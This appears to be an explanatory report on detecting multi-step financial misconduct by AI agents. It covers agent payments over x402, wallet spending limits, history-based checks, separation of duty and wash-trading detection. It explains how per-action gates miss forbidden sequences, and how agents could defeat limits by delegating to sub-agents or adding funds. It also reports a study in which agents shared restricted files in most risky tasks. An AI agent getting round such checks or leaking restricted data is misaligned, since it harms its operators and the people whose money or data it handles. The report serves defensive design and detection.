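# Detecting multi-step financial misconduct by AI agents from transaction histories

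## How AI agents handle money and what records they leave

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools. In finance, these actions are orders, payments and approvals. For example, an agent may trade crypto-assets for an investor, buy data one request at a time, or pay a company's suppliers. Some financial misconduct consists of steps that break no rule on their own. Wash trading makes a market look active without really changing who bears the risk. Fund diversion moves money away from its authorised owner, recipient or purpose. Either can happen through orders and payments that an agent had permission to make, so detecting it requires reading the transaction history, which is the time-ordered record of orders, trades, payments and approvals, with the accounts and amounts involved.

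Computers have placed orders on exchanges for decades. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) argues that agents are new in how much of the work they do without a person. Earlier systems automated a rule or a prediction, while an agent can gather information, weigh it, decide and execute. Gong thinks the most likely near-term arrangement is "bounded autonomy", in which agents work under supervision inside human decision processes. The supervision in current products varies. When Coinbase, the US crypto exchange, tested its own service for agents, Anthropic's Claude asked the user for confirmation in the chat before creating an order, while OpenAI's ChatGPT created the order in one turn.

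### A purchase

Suppose an investor asks an agent to find out what large holders of ether, a cryptocurrency, have been doing, and to spend no more than one dollar on data. The model relies on ordinary software to move the money. Part of its text output is a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the values to run it with, and the software executes that call. In Coinbase's service, the call names a data source from a catalogue and can include a price ceiling. It must also include a key that stays the same if the software retries, so that a time-out does not lead to a second payment.

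The payment runs over x402, an open protocol that attaches payments to web requests. According to Coinbase's *How it works*, the agent's software requests the data and the seller's server replies with a price. The software signs a payment and repeats the request. The server passes the signed payment to a facilitator, a third party that verifies it. The server does the work only after this check, then asks the facilitator to settle the payment and hands over the data. The facilitator broadcasts the payment to the blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, but it never holds the funds, according to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The money is usually USDC, a stablecoin, meaning a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one US dollar.

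Each step leaves its own record. The *x402 Protocol Reference* from Fireblocks, which runs a facilitator, lists the fields in the protocol's messages. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes what remains on Base, the blockchain that carries most of this traffic.

| Step | Fields in the record |
|---|---|
| Tool call | Data source, inputs, optional price ceiling, key against double payment |
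| Price quote | Web address of the resource, amount, token, network, recipient's address, time for which the quote holds |
| Signed authorisation | Payer, recipient, amount, start and end of validity, a number that works only once |
| Facilitator's verification | Valid or invalid, payer, reason for any refusal |
| Settlement result | Success or failure, transaction identifier, network, payer, amount |
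| Blockchain entry | Payer, recipient, amount, time, address that relayed the payment |

Only the blockchain entry is public, and it contains nothing about what the payer bought. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public ecosystem of AI agents, notes that the web exchange leaves no marker on the chain, so an x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer of the same technical type. A casual reader can also mistake who paid, because the address that sends the transaction belongs to the facilitator, which pays the network fee. The payer is whoever signed the authorisation.

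That signature authorises a transfer of a stated sum to a stated recipient until a stated time, but no money moves until the facilitator submits it, much as a manager may approve an invoice days before the company pays it. Coinbase also warns that a successful authorisation does not guarantee usable data, and advises agents to report separately whether the authorisation succeeded and whether they received usable data.

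Blockchain payments are also final once settled. Coinbase describes settled x402 payments as irreversible, so a buyer who later discovers a mistake must rely on the seller to refund the money. A cardholder, by contrast, can dispute a charge, and the bank can recover the money from the merchant weeks later.

### A trade

The investor now tells the agent to buy ether for 100 USDC. The agent's tool call for this trade has different fields: the product (here ETH-USDC, ether priced in USDC), the side (buy), the order type, the portfolio and the size. In Coinbase's software, the size is the amount to spend on a market purchase or the amount of the asset to sell in a sale. Coinbase reports that weaker models sometimes order the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars when the user meant USDC. A reviewer who has only the order cannot tell whether the user or the agent chose the product.

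Coinbase then checks the agent's permissions and spending limits on its own servers, where neither the prompt nor the agent can alter them. If the request passes, it becomes an order.

An order is an offer to buy or sell on certain terms. A trade occurs when the exchange matches that offer with someone else's. A market order executes immediately at the best available price. A limit order executes only at its stated price or better, so it may trade in several pieces or never, and the agent may cancel it first. The record of an order holds the account, asset, side (buy or sell), type, size, time and any price limit. The record of a trade holds the price and quantity at which two orders matched, and the fees. The exchange then updates its ledger. In a trade of ether for USDC, for example, it reduces the buyer's USDC balance and increases their ether balance, and does the reverse for the seller.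 An exchange that holds its customers' assets can do all this in its own books without any entry on a blockchain.

Ledgers list accounts rather than beneficial owners. An account's beneficial owner is the person or firm that bears its gains and losses, whatever name the account is held in. One owner can have a dozen accounts, and one account in a broker's name can hold the assets of thousands of clients. A public blockchain lists only addresses. Ling and colleagues looked for the smallest group of payers responsible for more than half of x402 payments on the Base blockchain. The group had 112 members when they counted each wallet separately, but three after they linked wallets through shared funding and deliberately similar addresses.

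### Agent wallets and their limits

An agent wallet is an account that an agent can pay from while the provider's systems keep the signing keys away from the model. After the model requests a payment, the request must pass a gate before it is signed. A gate is a check that can stop an action before it happens, while a monitor only observes and raises alerts.

Most gates on the market limit the amount, recipient, asset and rate of payments. Circle, the company that issues USDC, lets the owner of an agent wallet cap transfers per transaction, day, week and month; its documentation uses 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 USDC as an example. The owner can also allow or block particular recipients and contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and must confirm each change with a code sent by email. Rules can also be combined, as in an example from Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* that accepts transfers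 of up to 1 ether to any recipient and up to 2 ether to recipients on an approved list. These amount and recipient rules can be checked using only the requested transfer, while a daily cap also requires a running total of earlier payments.

For trading, Coinbase offers one limit on each order and another on the total for any 24 hours. It refuses orders that would exceed either limit and, while a limit applies, orders that it cannot value. The limits are optional, and without them orders have no cap. They do not cover orders that close a position, automatic exits attached to an earlier order, conversions between assets, or transfers between the customer's own portfolios. A customer can confine an agent to a separate portfolio, which then holds only crypto-assets for immediate purchase and sale. The service's tools cannot withdraw money except to make x402 payments of up to 5 USDC each to data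 providers that Coinbase has selected. The investor's one-dollar budget in the example above is an instruction to the model, which Coinbase distinguishes from a limit that its servers enforce.

Products called "agent wallets" differ in what they let an agent do. In one Coinbase wallet, the agent can pay x402 sellers but cannot send money to other addresses, add funds or change its limits. Coinbase's command-line version lets an agent send money and trade tokens. Providers also add their own screening. In *Agent Wallets*, Circle promises a sanctions check on every transfer before it reaches the blockchain, and in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Coinbase advertises automatic blocking of high-risk transactions.

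Gates also record the requests they screen. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, built a simulated exchange for ten AI agents. In half of their runs, a gate in front of the exchange gave each financial request a verdict of Allow, Flag or Block. Only Block held a request back. Flag worked like a monitor, recording a risk while the request went ahead. The exchange could still reject a request marked Allow, so the log of verdicts is only a record of requests. Finding out what moved also requires checking the balances.

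### How much agents use these systems

x402 is one of several protocols for agent payments. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis, lists it beside the Machine Payments Protocol of Stripe and Tempo Labs, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and finds that x402 has by far the most deployed traffic. Coinbase has since handed it to an independent body, the x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July 2026 with 40 members.

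The x402 project claimed more than 100 million payments within months of its start in May 2025. An independent count by Ling and colleagues makes a figure of that size credible, though the number of payments is not a reliable measure of demand. They found 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth \$44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Some 21% went from a wallet to itself or circulated inside a provably closed group of wallets. Three wallets that paid almost only themselves in November 2025 account for 27 million payments. Another 64% passed between wallets that the researchers could link to each other, and 15% went to a party outside any group they had identified.

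At most \$20.3 million was not provably circular, and only \$187,861 demonstrably reached a service in the public catalogue of x402 sellers. The genuine total may lie anywhere between these figures, because linked wallets can belong to a platform that legitimately funds its customers' agents from one treasury, and a seller outside the catalogue may be genuine. These figures also don't show the number of AI agents, since the buyer in an x402 payment can equally be an application operated by a person, as Circle notes. Orders that agents place on an exchange are even harder for outsiders to count, because the exchange records them in its own books.

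### Who can watch

Five parties are in a position to notice misconduct, each with a different part of the record:

- The firm that runs the agent sees the instructions, the model's output, the tool calls and the movements on its own accounts.
- The wallet provider sees each request for a signature, with its amount and recipient, and the limits in force at the time.
- The bank sees transfers into and out of the accounts it keeps, and knows in whose names it opened them.
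- The exchange sees every order, cancellation and trade on its own market, including both sides of each trade.
- The regulator sees what firms must report and what it demands from them, and can read public blockchains like anyone else.

### Two cases

Both of these cases are invented. In both, the agents stay within their permissions throughout.

A trading firm owns two accounts at the same exchange and runs an agent on each. Both agents may trade a little-known token, with a limit of \$5,000 per order and \$10,000 per day. At 10 a.m. the first agent offers 1,000 tokens at \$2 each, and the second agent buys them. At 3 p.m. the second agent offers 1,000 tokens at the same price, and the first buys them. Each account ends the day with as many tokens as it started with and slightly less cash because of fees. The exchange publicly reports a volume of 2,000 tokens for the day.

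A manufacturer's agent handles supplier invoices. It is allowed to change a supplier's bank details when the supplier writes with new ones, approve any invoice under \$5,000 that matches a purchase order, and pay approved invoices to the account on file. On Tuesday an email arrives in a supplier's name with new bank details, and the agent updates the file. On Thursday it approves a \$4,200 invoice that matches an order for machine parts, and on Friday it pays the invoice to the new account. Two weeks later the supplier calls to say it hasn't been paid.

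## Why a check on single actions cannot see a forbidden sequence

In both invented cases, each action looks ordinary. Traders routinely offer 1,000 tokens at \$2, and \$4,200 is a plausible price for machine parts. A rule that catches either case has to refer to earlier events. A per-action check decides from the requested action alone, so it cannot apply such a rule, however accurate it is.

### The same request after two histories

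The argument rests on three premises:

1. A per-action check gives identical requests the same verdict.
2. Some rules permit a request after one history and forbid the same request after another.
3. The request does not contain the part of the history that makes the difference.

Together they imply that the check gets one of the two situations wrong, since it either allows the request and lets a forbidden action through or blocks it and stops a permitted one. Blocking at random doesn't help. A check that blocks the request with probability p wrongly stops the permitted action at rate p and wrongly allows the forbidden one at rate 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The same holds for a check built on a very capable AI model, as long as the model receives only the request.

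*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that buys office supplies for a company. The agent may not spend more than \$100 on one purchase without approval, or more than \$250 in a day. One day it makes three purchases of \$90.

| Purchase | Spent before | Spent after | Check on the price alone | Check on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
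| \$90 | \$0 | \$90 | Allow | Allow |
| \$90 | \$90 | \$180 | Allow | Allow |
| \$90 | \$180 | \$270 | Allow | Block |

The three requests may differ only in the time of day, which does not show how much the agent has already spent. A check on the price must therefore treat the last purchase like the others. Blocking every \$90 purchase would stop the company from exceeding its daily limit this way, but it would also block a single \$90 purchase, which the policy allows.

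The second premise does not hold for every rule. A ban on paying a particular address applies whatever the agent did before, so a per-action check can enforce it. The third premise can also fail. If every request had to include the day's spending so far, a check could read that history from the request. Someone would then have to keep the figure correct, and if the agent supplied it, the limit would depend on the agent's own bookkeeping.

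### Rules about sequences

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) provides a theory of such rules. It represents an execution, which is everything a program does in one run, as a sequence of steps. A policy is a *property* if one can judge each execution without comparing it with others. It is a *safety property* if, in addition, every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. The daily limit is a safety property (provided that refunds don't count), because a day's spending of \$270 stays above \$250 whatever the agent does next.

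Schneider proved that a mechanism that only monitors a program's steps, and halts the program before a bad one, can enforce nothing except safety properties. Such a mechanism can use only the steps taken so far and the one about to happen, without information about the future or other ways the run could have gone.

Schneider specified these rules with a *security automaton*. It consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of states with one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the next states for each state and input. The automaton takes the program's steps as inputs, one at a time. If its current state has no transition for the next step, it rejects that step and the mechanism stops the program. Schneider's first example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this rule has two states, "no file read yet" and "file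 read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, which has no transition for sending a message.

For the purchasing agent, the state is the amount s spent so far, which starts at 0 each day. Leaving approvals aside, a purchase of x dollars has a transition only if

x ≤ 100 and s + x ≤ 250,

and the new state is then s + x. This is a history-based check, meaning that its verdict depends on earlier actions as well as the present one. A per-action check is the special case of an automaton with a single state, whose list of acceptable actions can never change.

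Several automata can run side by side, and a step goes ahead only if all of them accept it. A company can therefore add an approval rule to a spending limit without rewriting either. Schneider also gives an example in which a seller who has taken a customer's payment may do nothing else until it has served that customer. This automaton does not guarantee the service, because the seller can stop after taking the payment, and halting the seller would not get the customer served.

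### What a check must remember

The argument about two histories also determines how much memory a rule needs. A check must distinguish two histories if some later series of requests is permitted after one and forbidden after the other. It can ignore every other difference. Suppose one agent has spent \$90 and another \$95. Two more purchases of \$80 each would bring the first to \$250, which is within the limit, and the second to \$255, which is not, so the check must distinguish \$90 from \$95. It doesn't need to record what each agent bought, from whom or in what order. There are 25,001 permitted totals in cents, so the check can store an agent's total in two bytes.

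Other rules need more.

| Rule | What the check must remember | What makes the memory grow |
|---|---|---|
| At most \$250 per calendar day | One running total | Nothing |
| At most \$250 in any 24 hours | The amount and time of each payment in the last 24 hours | Payments per day |
| Nobody approves an invoice that they entered | Who carried out each step on each open invoice | Open invoices |
| Accounts with one owner may not pass an asset back and forth | Who owns each account, its holdings, and recent trades within the group | Accounts, assets and trades |
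| No payments out of money from a forbidden source | The origin of each part of each balance | Accounts, sources and transfers |

The rule on the origin of money also needs a convention for deciding which money a payment uses. If an account receives \$500 from a forbidden source and \$500 from ordinary sales, and then pays out \$300, its balance doesn't show which money left. The convention could be that the oldest money leaves first, for example, or that every payment takes a proportional share from each source.

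Schneider accepted that some safety properties need unlimited memory, but he saw no reason to expect this of the policies that real systems use. His view fits spending limits and invoice approvals, but it fits less well with tracing money through many accounts, where even a simple rule can require a long record.

### Separation of duty and the Chinese Wall

Finance relied on history-based rules before anyone expressed them as automata. In 1987, Clark and Wilson described *separation of duty* as a basic control against fraud and error in commercial computing. The rule splits an operation into parts and requires a different person for each.

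*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) uses invoices to explain why enforcing separation of duty can require a record of earlier work. Someone enters an invoice, someone verifies it against the goods and the agreed price, and someone authorises the payment. A company could permanently assign these tasks to clerks, purchasing officers and supervisors respectively. A check can enforce this *static* separation of duty using only the user's role and the requested task.

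Real offices are more flexible. A purchasing officer with nothing to do helps to enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor verifies a complicated one. The company forbids an officer from verifying an invoice that they entered, and a supervisor from authorising a payment that they verified. Under this *dynamic* separation of duty, a user may carry out a task on an invoice only if they are authorised to do that kind of task and have done no other task on that invoice. An officer may therefore be allowed to verify one invoice but not the next, even though their role and the task are the same.

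Nash and Poland proposed storing the history that the check needs on the invoice itself. Each invoice carries a label with a space for every type of task. The space holds the name of the user who did the task, or a marker that the task is not permitted or has not been done yet. The check reads the label, confirms that the user's name does not appear beside another task, and adds the name once the task is done. If someone later changes the invoice in a way that invalidates an earlier task, the system resets that task's space, and someone must repeat the task.

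This check would stop the manufacturer's agent in the invented case from paying the invoice on Friday, because the same agent approved it on Thursday. But if the manufacturer gave payments to another agent, the payment would pass the check and the money would still go to the new account. The first agent changed the bank details in the supplier's file, and the label on the invoice cannot record that change. To catch it, a rule must connect the supplier's file to the invoice. Separate agents may also provide less protection than separate people. If both agents run on the same model and read the same email, they are likely to make the same mistake. Kurady and colleagues raise this problem for detectors that use one language model to review another's judgement.

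The *Chinese Wall* policy, which Brewer and Nash published in 1989, addresses conflicts of interest among consultants and contractors by grouping companies into classes of competitors. A consultant who has read no files may choose any company in a class, such as either of two banks. After reading one bank's files, the consultant may not open the other bank's but may still open an oil company's. The University of Texas lecture *The Chinese Wall Policy* describes these accesses as "sensitive to the history of past accesses". The policy also restricts writing, since a consultant could otherwise copy one bank's secrets into the oil company's files, where a colleague who advises the other bank might read them. To apply the reading rule, a check must remember which companies' files each person has opened.

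### Four kinds of compositional violation

Kurady and colleagues call the general failure a *compositional policy violation*. Every step passes the check that applies to it and every component does its job correctly, but the whole sequence violates the policy. They describe four kinds, mainly with illustrative examples from insurance. The classification is useful, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiment or evidence of how often such violations occur. Three of its four authors give addresses at the same company.

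The three \$90 purchases are a *cumulative sum violation*. Each purchase passes its own check, but nothing checks the total. The quantities can also be of different kinds. A loan applicant's income, requested amount and debt-to-income ratio may each pass their own test while the combined risk score exceeds the level at which a person should review the loan. Kurady and colleagues compare the pattern to structuring, the splitting of a sum into smaller transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. US law also defines structuring over related transactions. Keeping a total is easy, but the check must also know which purchases to include. If an agent splits its purchases between two accounts, each account's total can look harmless, and the violation is visible only when the accounts are linked.

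*Threshold laundering* is their name for a late change to a value that has already passed its check. Despite the name, the change need not be deliberate. In their example, an insurer requires a manager to review any applicant with more than \$250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document lists losses of \$210,000, so the check correctly sends the application for an automatic quote. Another document then adds a claim of \$75,000 from the same period, which brings the losses to \$285,000. The check has already run, and the step that updates the total doesn't apply the rule again, so the applicant gets a quote without a manager's review.

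The manufacturer's agent had authority to approve only invoices under \$5,000. The equivalent case would be an invoice that the agent approves at \$4,200 and the supplier corrects to \$5,600 before payment. Comparing the amount again at payment would catch this. Nash and Poland's label would also catch it, because the correction would reset the approval.

A single check at the point of payment can cover the amount, the recipient and the approvals together if all of them are final before the money moves. It must still read what earlier steps recorded, so it is a history-based check. Kurady and colleagues accept that running a check last works for one quantity, but argue that it fails when several quantities become final at different steps, because no position is late enough for all of them. That goes too far for payments, but it does apply where a value can change after the commitment, as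 when an insurer amends a policy already in force.

Handling a late change requires rerunning an existing check on the final value, but a cumulative sum needs a new check on a total that no step has calculated so far.

In *authority creep*, earlier steps settle a question that someone else is supposed to decide. Suppose an insurer sends any application with three or more material exceptions to a senior person. The software finds four possible exceptions. In one step it treats two addresses as the same property, in another it removes a claim as a duplicate, and in a third it dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. One exception is left, so nobody senior reviews the application. Kurady and colleagues point out that no single step is to blame, because any one removal would have left three exceptions, and which removal takes the count below three depends on the order of the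 steps.

The example is a weak illustration of authority creep because the paper excludes the correction of plain errors. Removing a duplicate claim and recognising that two addresses are the same property both look like such corrections. If both are right, the application had only two exceptions to begin with and needed no senior review. A detector would need to separate corrections from judgements, which it can't do by counting removals.

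*Context collapse* happens when a series of accurate summaries leaves out what the final reviewer needed. In the paper's example, the original application contains five facts that together call for a referral. Each step shortens the file, and a loss "under investigation" becomes a loss of \$180,000. The underwriter receives only one of the five facts and approves the application. Because each summary is faithful to the one before it, the omission can be found only by comparing the final summary with the original. A payment agent could produce the same result by giving its manager an invoice with the correct amount, order and supplier without mentioning that the bank details changed on Tuesday.

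*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case outside finance, arguing that security for agents should cover the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of actions and the changes they cause, because permitted actions can jointly break a limit on the system. In one example, an agent that allocates capacity on a mobile network gradually lowers the priority of the emergency services. Each change passes its local check, until the network misses the time within which it must restore their service. The paper sets out a vision and has no experiments. It claims that no deployed mechanism connects the actions available to an agent with the sequences that the governing standards permit. Daily spending caps in agent wallets are a modest exception, since they are in use and depend on history. The claim is more convincing for rules that come from regulation or involve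 several agents, where a single counter is not enough.

### Smaller limits and prefunded wallets

Lowering the limit on each purchase would only increase the number of purchases it takes to break the daily limit. If each purchase costs at most c and the agent makes at most n of them, the total cannot exceed n × c. With a limit of \$100 per purchase, two purchases are certain to stay within the daily limit of \$250, but a third can exceed it. A limit of \$50 makes five purchases safe, but a sixth can still break the daily limit, and the agent can no longer buy a \$90 item.

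A limit above zero on each purchase cannot cap total spending unless the number of purchases is also limited. A check could count purchases or allow only one every few hours, but it would need memory to store the count or the time of the last purchase. The problem is especially serious for small automated payments. For example, Coinbase's ceiling of 5 USDC on each x402 payment to its selected data providers allows 50 payments totaling 250 USDC and does not prevent further payments.

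A prefunded wallet works better. The company puts \$250 into it each morning, and a payment goes through only if the balance covers it. This enforces the limit without a list of purchases because the balance reflects what the agent has already spent. After two purchases of \$90, the balance is \$70, so a third is declined. The argument about two histories still holds, since the same \$90 request is approved or declined depending on the balance.

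The company must top the wallet up *to* \$250 each morning. If it adds \$250 to whatever is left, an agent that spent nothing on Monday can spend \$500 on Tuesday. Refunds during the day also raise the balance and allow further purchases. The agent must not be able to add funds, because that would erase the record of spending on which the limit depends. Schneider makes the general point that the controlled program must not be able to alter the automaton's state.

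Delegation can also defeat the limit. If the purchasing agent hands work to two other agents and each receives its own wallet with \$250, the three agents can spend \$750 in total. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats security as a "path property" of the sequence of actions and requires budgets to narrow when one agent calls another. For the limit to hold, the other two agents' allowances must come out of the original \$250.

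A balance also stores only one kind of history. It can't show who approved an invoice, where the money came from, or whether a purchase returned an asset to its previous owner.

### Facts outside the action history

Even a check that remembers every action the agent has taken cannot detect some violations. In the invented trading case, the two accounts belong to one firm, but the orders contain no record of this. In the manufacturer's case, the bank details came from someone other than the supplier, but the agent's record contains only an email in the supplier's name. As before, if the same history is acceptable under one set of facts and forbidden under another, a check that lacks those facts must get one of the two cases wrong.

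Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested how agents behave when such facts are missing. They wrote 120 office tasks involving email and shared files: 60 that would lead to a violation and 60 safe counterparts. In one task, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, titled "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay information that only managers and the personnel department may read, but nothing in the folder or the file indicates this restriction.

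Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted every task, with instructions to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. Wu and Gong had people review all 600 runs. Each model committed a violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky tasks, for a combined rate of 95%. When the researchers added the organisation's general rules to the instructions, but still not the facts about particular files and people, the combined rate fell to 41%, with individual models ranging from 25% to 85%.

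The researchers then compared two ways to detect violations in the original runs. A simple filter searched the visible text for signs such as salary terms and sums of money. Its alerts were correct 96% of the time (precision), but it caught only 40% of the true violations (recall). Their system, Sentinel, also had a database of the people, files, projects and restrictions in the organisation. It missed 37 of 304 violations, a recall of about 88%, and raised five false alarms.

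Facts missing from this database limited detection, however good the rules were. In a separate test that started from perfect recall, the researchers removed entries at random. Average recall fell to 52% with half the entries left. With none left, it was still 20%, because some rules depended only on where the conversation had started.

These rates should not be applied to payments. The tasks concern office documents, and the instructions pushed the models to act. The same researchers also wrote the tasks, the database and the detector, so the database contained every fact needed to detect the planned violations. The detector's dependence on facts does apply to payments, because a payment check without data on who owns the accounts has the same limitation as Sentinel without its database.

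A check can lack both the relevant facts and the relevant history. In one of the study's eight categories, an agent reads a confidential report and later sends a summary to someone outside the organisation. To detect this, a check needs a record that the agent read the report and information that the report is confidential. The models committed the violation in 34 of 35 runs of these tasks. For these cases, Sentinel lists every document read in the session and compares the list with the recipient's permissions before anything leaves the organisation. A rule about the origin of money needs a similar list, but the agent may have received the money through accounts whose records are missing.

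### What a gate can stop in time

Even a check with the necessary memory and facts may be unable to prevent a violation. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The violation happens when the time runs out, and no mechanism can stop time from passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) added to the theory a distinction between actions that a mechanism can prevent and actions that it can only observe. Its first example is a rule that forbids a login for three time units after a failure. A mechanism can enforce this rule without controlling failures or clocks, because it can refuse the login. Its second example is a rule that requires a delivery within three time units after each request. A mechanism can detect a violation of this rule but cannot prevent it, because the passage of time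 completes the violation.

A company may forbid payments to a supplier for three days after the supplier's bank details change. A gate cannot stop an email with new details from arriving, but it can hold the payment. If the company instead requires a seller to deliver within three days of payment, a monitor can only report a missed deadline.

What a check can prevent also depends on who operates it. Suppose a trading firm wants to stop its two accounts from trading with each other. An exchange can refuse to match their orders, but the firm controls only the orders it sends, and it may be unable to prevent a match once both are on the exchange. It could instead never have a buy order in one account and a sell order in the other for the same token at the same time. This stricter rule prevents the forbidden trades, but it also blocks orders that would have traded with other parties. Schneider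 noted that a mechanism can always enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, though doing so blocks some acceptable behaviour.

A gate can enforce some policies only by applying a stricter rule. Whether secret information influenced an action is not a property in Schneider's sense, because the answer depends on what would have happened if the information had been different, and a single execution doesn't show that. A ban on trading on a client's secrets has the same problem, since an agent might have placed the same order without them. The Chinese Wall avoids this problem by controlling who can read the secrets, so it also keeps out people who would never have misused them.

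Other violations become recognisable only after part of the harm is done. In the invented case, an exchange that does not know one firm owns both accounts has no reason to refuse the morning trade. The pair of trades looks suspicious because the afternoon order would return the tokens to the account that sold them, at the same price. A gate that compares the afternoon order with the morning trade before matching could still refuse the order, but by then the exchange has already published the morning's 1,000 tokens as part of the day's volume.

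## Wash trading: definition and detection

In the invented trading case, the exchange reported a day's volume of 2,000 tokens, although the firm behind both accounts neither gained nor lost any tokens that day. Securities and derivatives laws forbid this kind of trading. They define it by who owns the accounts and who bears the risk. A list of trades does not show either, so detectors look for patterns that usually accompany common ownership.

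### What the law forbids

US law has separate rules for derivatives and securities. Section 4c(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act, codified as *§ 6c. Prohibited transactions*, covers futures, options and swaps. It bans any transaction that has the character of a "wash sale" or "accommodation trade", any fictitious sale, and any transaction that puts on record a price that is not "true and bona fide". The section defines none of these terms. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. The definition describes transactions that give the appearance of purchases and sales "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position".

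Section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78i) is more specific. It covers a transaction that involves no change in beneficial ownership. It also covers an order that someone enters knowing of an opposite order of substantially the same size, time and price. These matched orders can come from different owners. In either case, the person must act for the purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance of active trading or of the market for the security.

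The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), gives a non-exhaustive list of indicators of manipulation, none of which necessarily amounts to manipulation by itself. One indicator is whether transactions lead to no change in beneficial ownership. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) clarifies this indicator by describing wash trades as arrangements to buy or sell with "no change in beneficial interests or market risk", or in which the interest or risk passes between parties acting in concert. Signs of wash trading include unusual repetition of a transaction among a few parties and trades that change the valuation of a position without changing its size.

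All of these texts describe a recorded sale that leaves the risk with the same owner or within a group that acts together. When a single owner trades q tokens between two of their accounts, one account gains q and the other loses q, so the owner's total does not change. The 10 a.m. trade in the invented case therefore leaves beneficial ownership unchanged, and a detector with account ownership data can establish this without waiting for the 3 p.m. trade.

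Whether the trade breaks the law also depends on the firm's purpose and the token. The Securities Exchange Act applies only if the token is a security, and section 4c(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act does not cover an immediate exchange of tokens for dollars.

### Lawful trading that looks similar

Two strategies of one firm can trade with each other by accident. One algorithm sells a share because its price has risen, another buys it to track an index, and the exchange matches their orders. Under *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, members of FINRA, the body that oversees US securities brokers, may not report a transaction as a purchase or sale unless they believe it was genuine. The rule's supplementary material, in force since August 2014 according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014), uses the term "self-trades" for unintentional matches within one firm that leave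 beneficial ownership unchanged.

FINRA generally accepts self-trades as genuine if the orders come from unrelated algorithms or separate strategies. Firms must still have procedures to review their trading for patterns of self-trades from a single algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones, and to prevent such patterns. FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the same unit at the lowest level of the firm's system of internal controls. In a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) release on the proposal, FINRA adds that frequent self-trades may raise a presumption of intent even when the algorithms are unrelated.

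This presumption depends on how a firm organises its controls, not on how many accounts it uses. Two AI agents that trade from separate accounts under the same desk and controls would probably count as related. If they kept trading with each other, the firm could not simply explain each match as an accident.

Market making can also resemble wash trading. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same asset throughout the day and earns the difference between the two prices. It may trade thousands of times and finish with no position. However, it trades with other people, and it loses money if the price moves against it between a purchase and a sale.

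High volume, speed and a final position of zero are weak evidence of wash trading unless the counterparties also look suspicious, because arbitrage can produce the same pattern. An arbitrageur buys something where it is cheap and sells it, or an equivalent, where the price is higher. Sirolly and colleagues cite an analysis of Intrade, a former prediction market, during the 2012 US presidential election. Two of the largest traders, both arbitrageurs, closed more than half of their positions within the same second.

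In US tax law, a "wash sale" is different from a wash trade. If an investor sells shares at a loss and buys the same shares within 30 days before or after the sale, the investor can't deduct the loss yet. Both trades can be with strangers at market prices, and the rule doesn't imply that the investor deceived the market.

### Finding closed groups of accounts

Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, turned the idea of an unchanged position into a calculation. They studied IDEX and EtherDelta, two early exchanges that settled trades on the Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain gave them the accounts on both sides of 8.9 million trades between February 2017 and May 2020. Their method has six steps:

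1. Draw a graph for each token, with a node for every account and an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade. Label each arrow with the number of tokens.
2. Find groups in which a path of arrows leads from every account to every other. Graph theory calls such a group a *strongly connected component*. If it has two or more accounts, it contains at least one loop.
3. Count how often each group recurs. The algorithm merges parallel arrows into one arrow with a count, records the groups, subtracts one from every count and removes arrows that reach zero. It repeats this until no arrows remain. If A sold to B five times and B sold to A three times, the group of A and B has a count of three.
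4. Keep only groups with a count of at least 100, to exclude loops that arise by chance.
5. Sort each group's trades in a token into windows of one hour. Repeat the search with windows of one day and then one week, leaving out trades that already have a label.
6. Calculate how much each account's position changed within the window. If no position changed by more than 1% of the average trade size, label the trades as wash trades. Otherwise, remove the last trade and calculate again, as long as at least two trades remain.

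In symbols, the last step accepts a set of n trades with total volume V if every account's net change p satisfies

|p| ≤ 0.01 × V / n.

The tolerance allows for traders who vary the amounts slightly and for fees that reduce what they can pass on. For example, A might sell 100 tokens to B, B might sell 100 to C, and C might sell 99.5 back to A.

| Trade | Net change for A | Net change for B | Net change for C |
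|---|---|---|---|
| A sells 100 to B | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| B sells 100 to C | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| C sells 99.5 to A | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The volume is 299.5 tokens, the average trade is about 99.8, and the tolerance is just under 1 token. No position has moved by more than 0.5 tokens, so the three trades pass the test. If C later sells A another 40 tokens in the same window, the four trades together fail, because A's position is now up by 39.5 tokens. The algorithm then removes the last trade and finds the loop.

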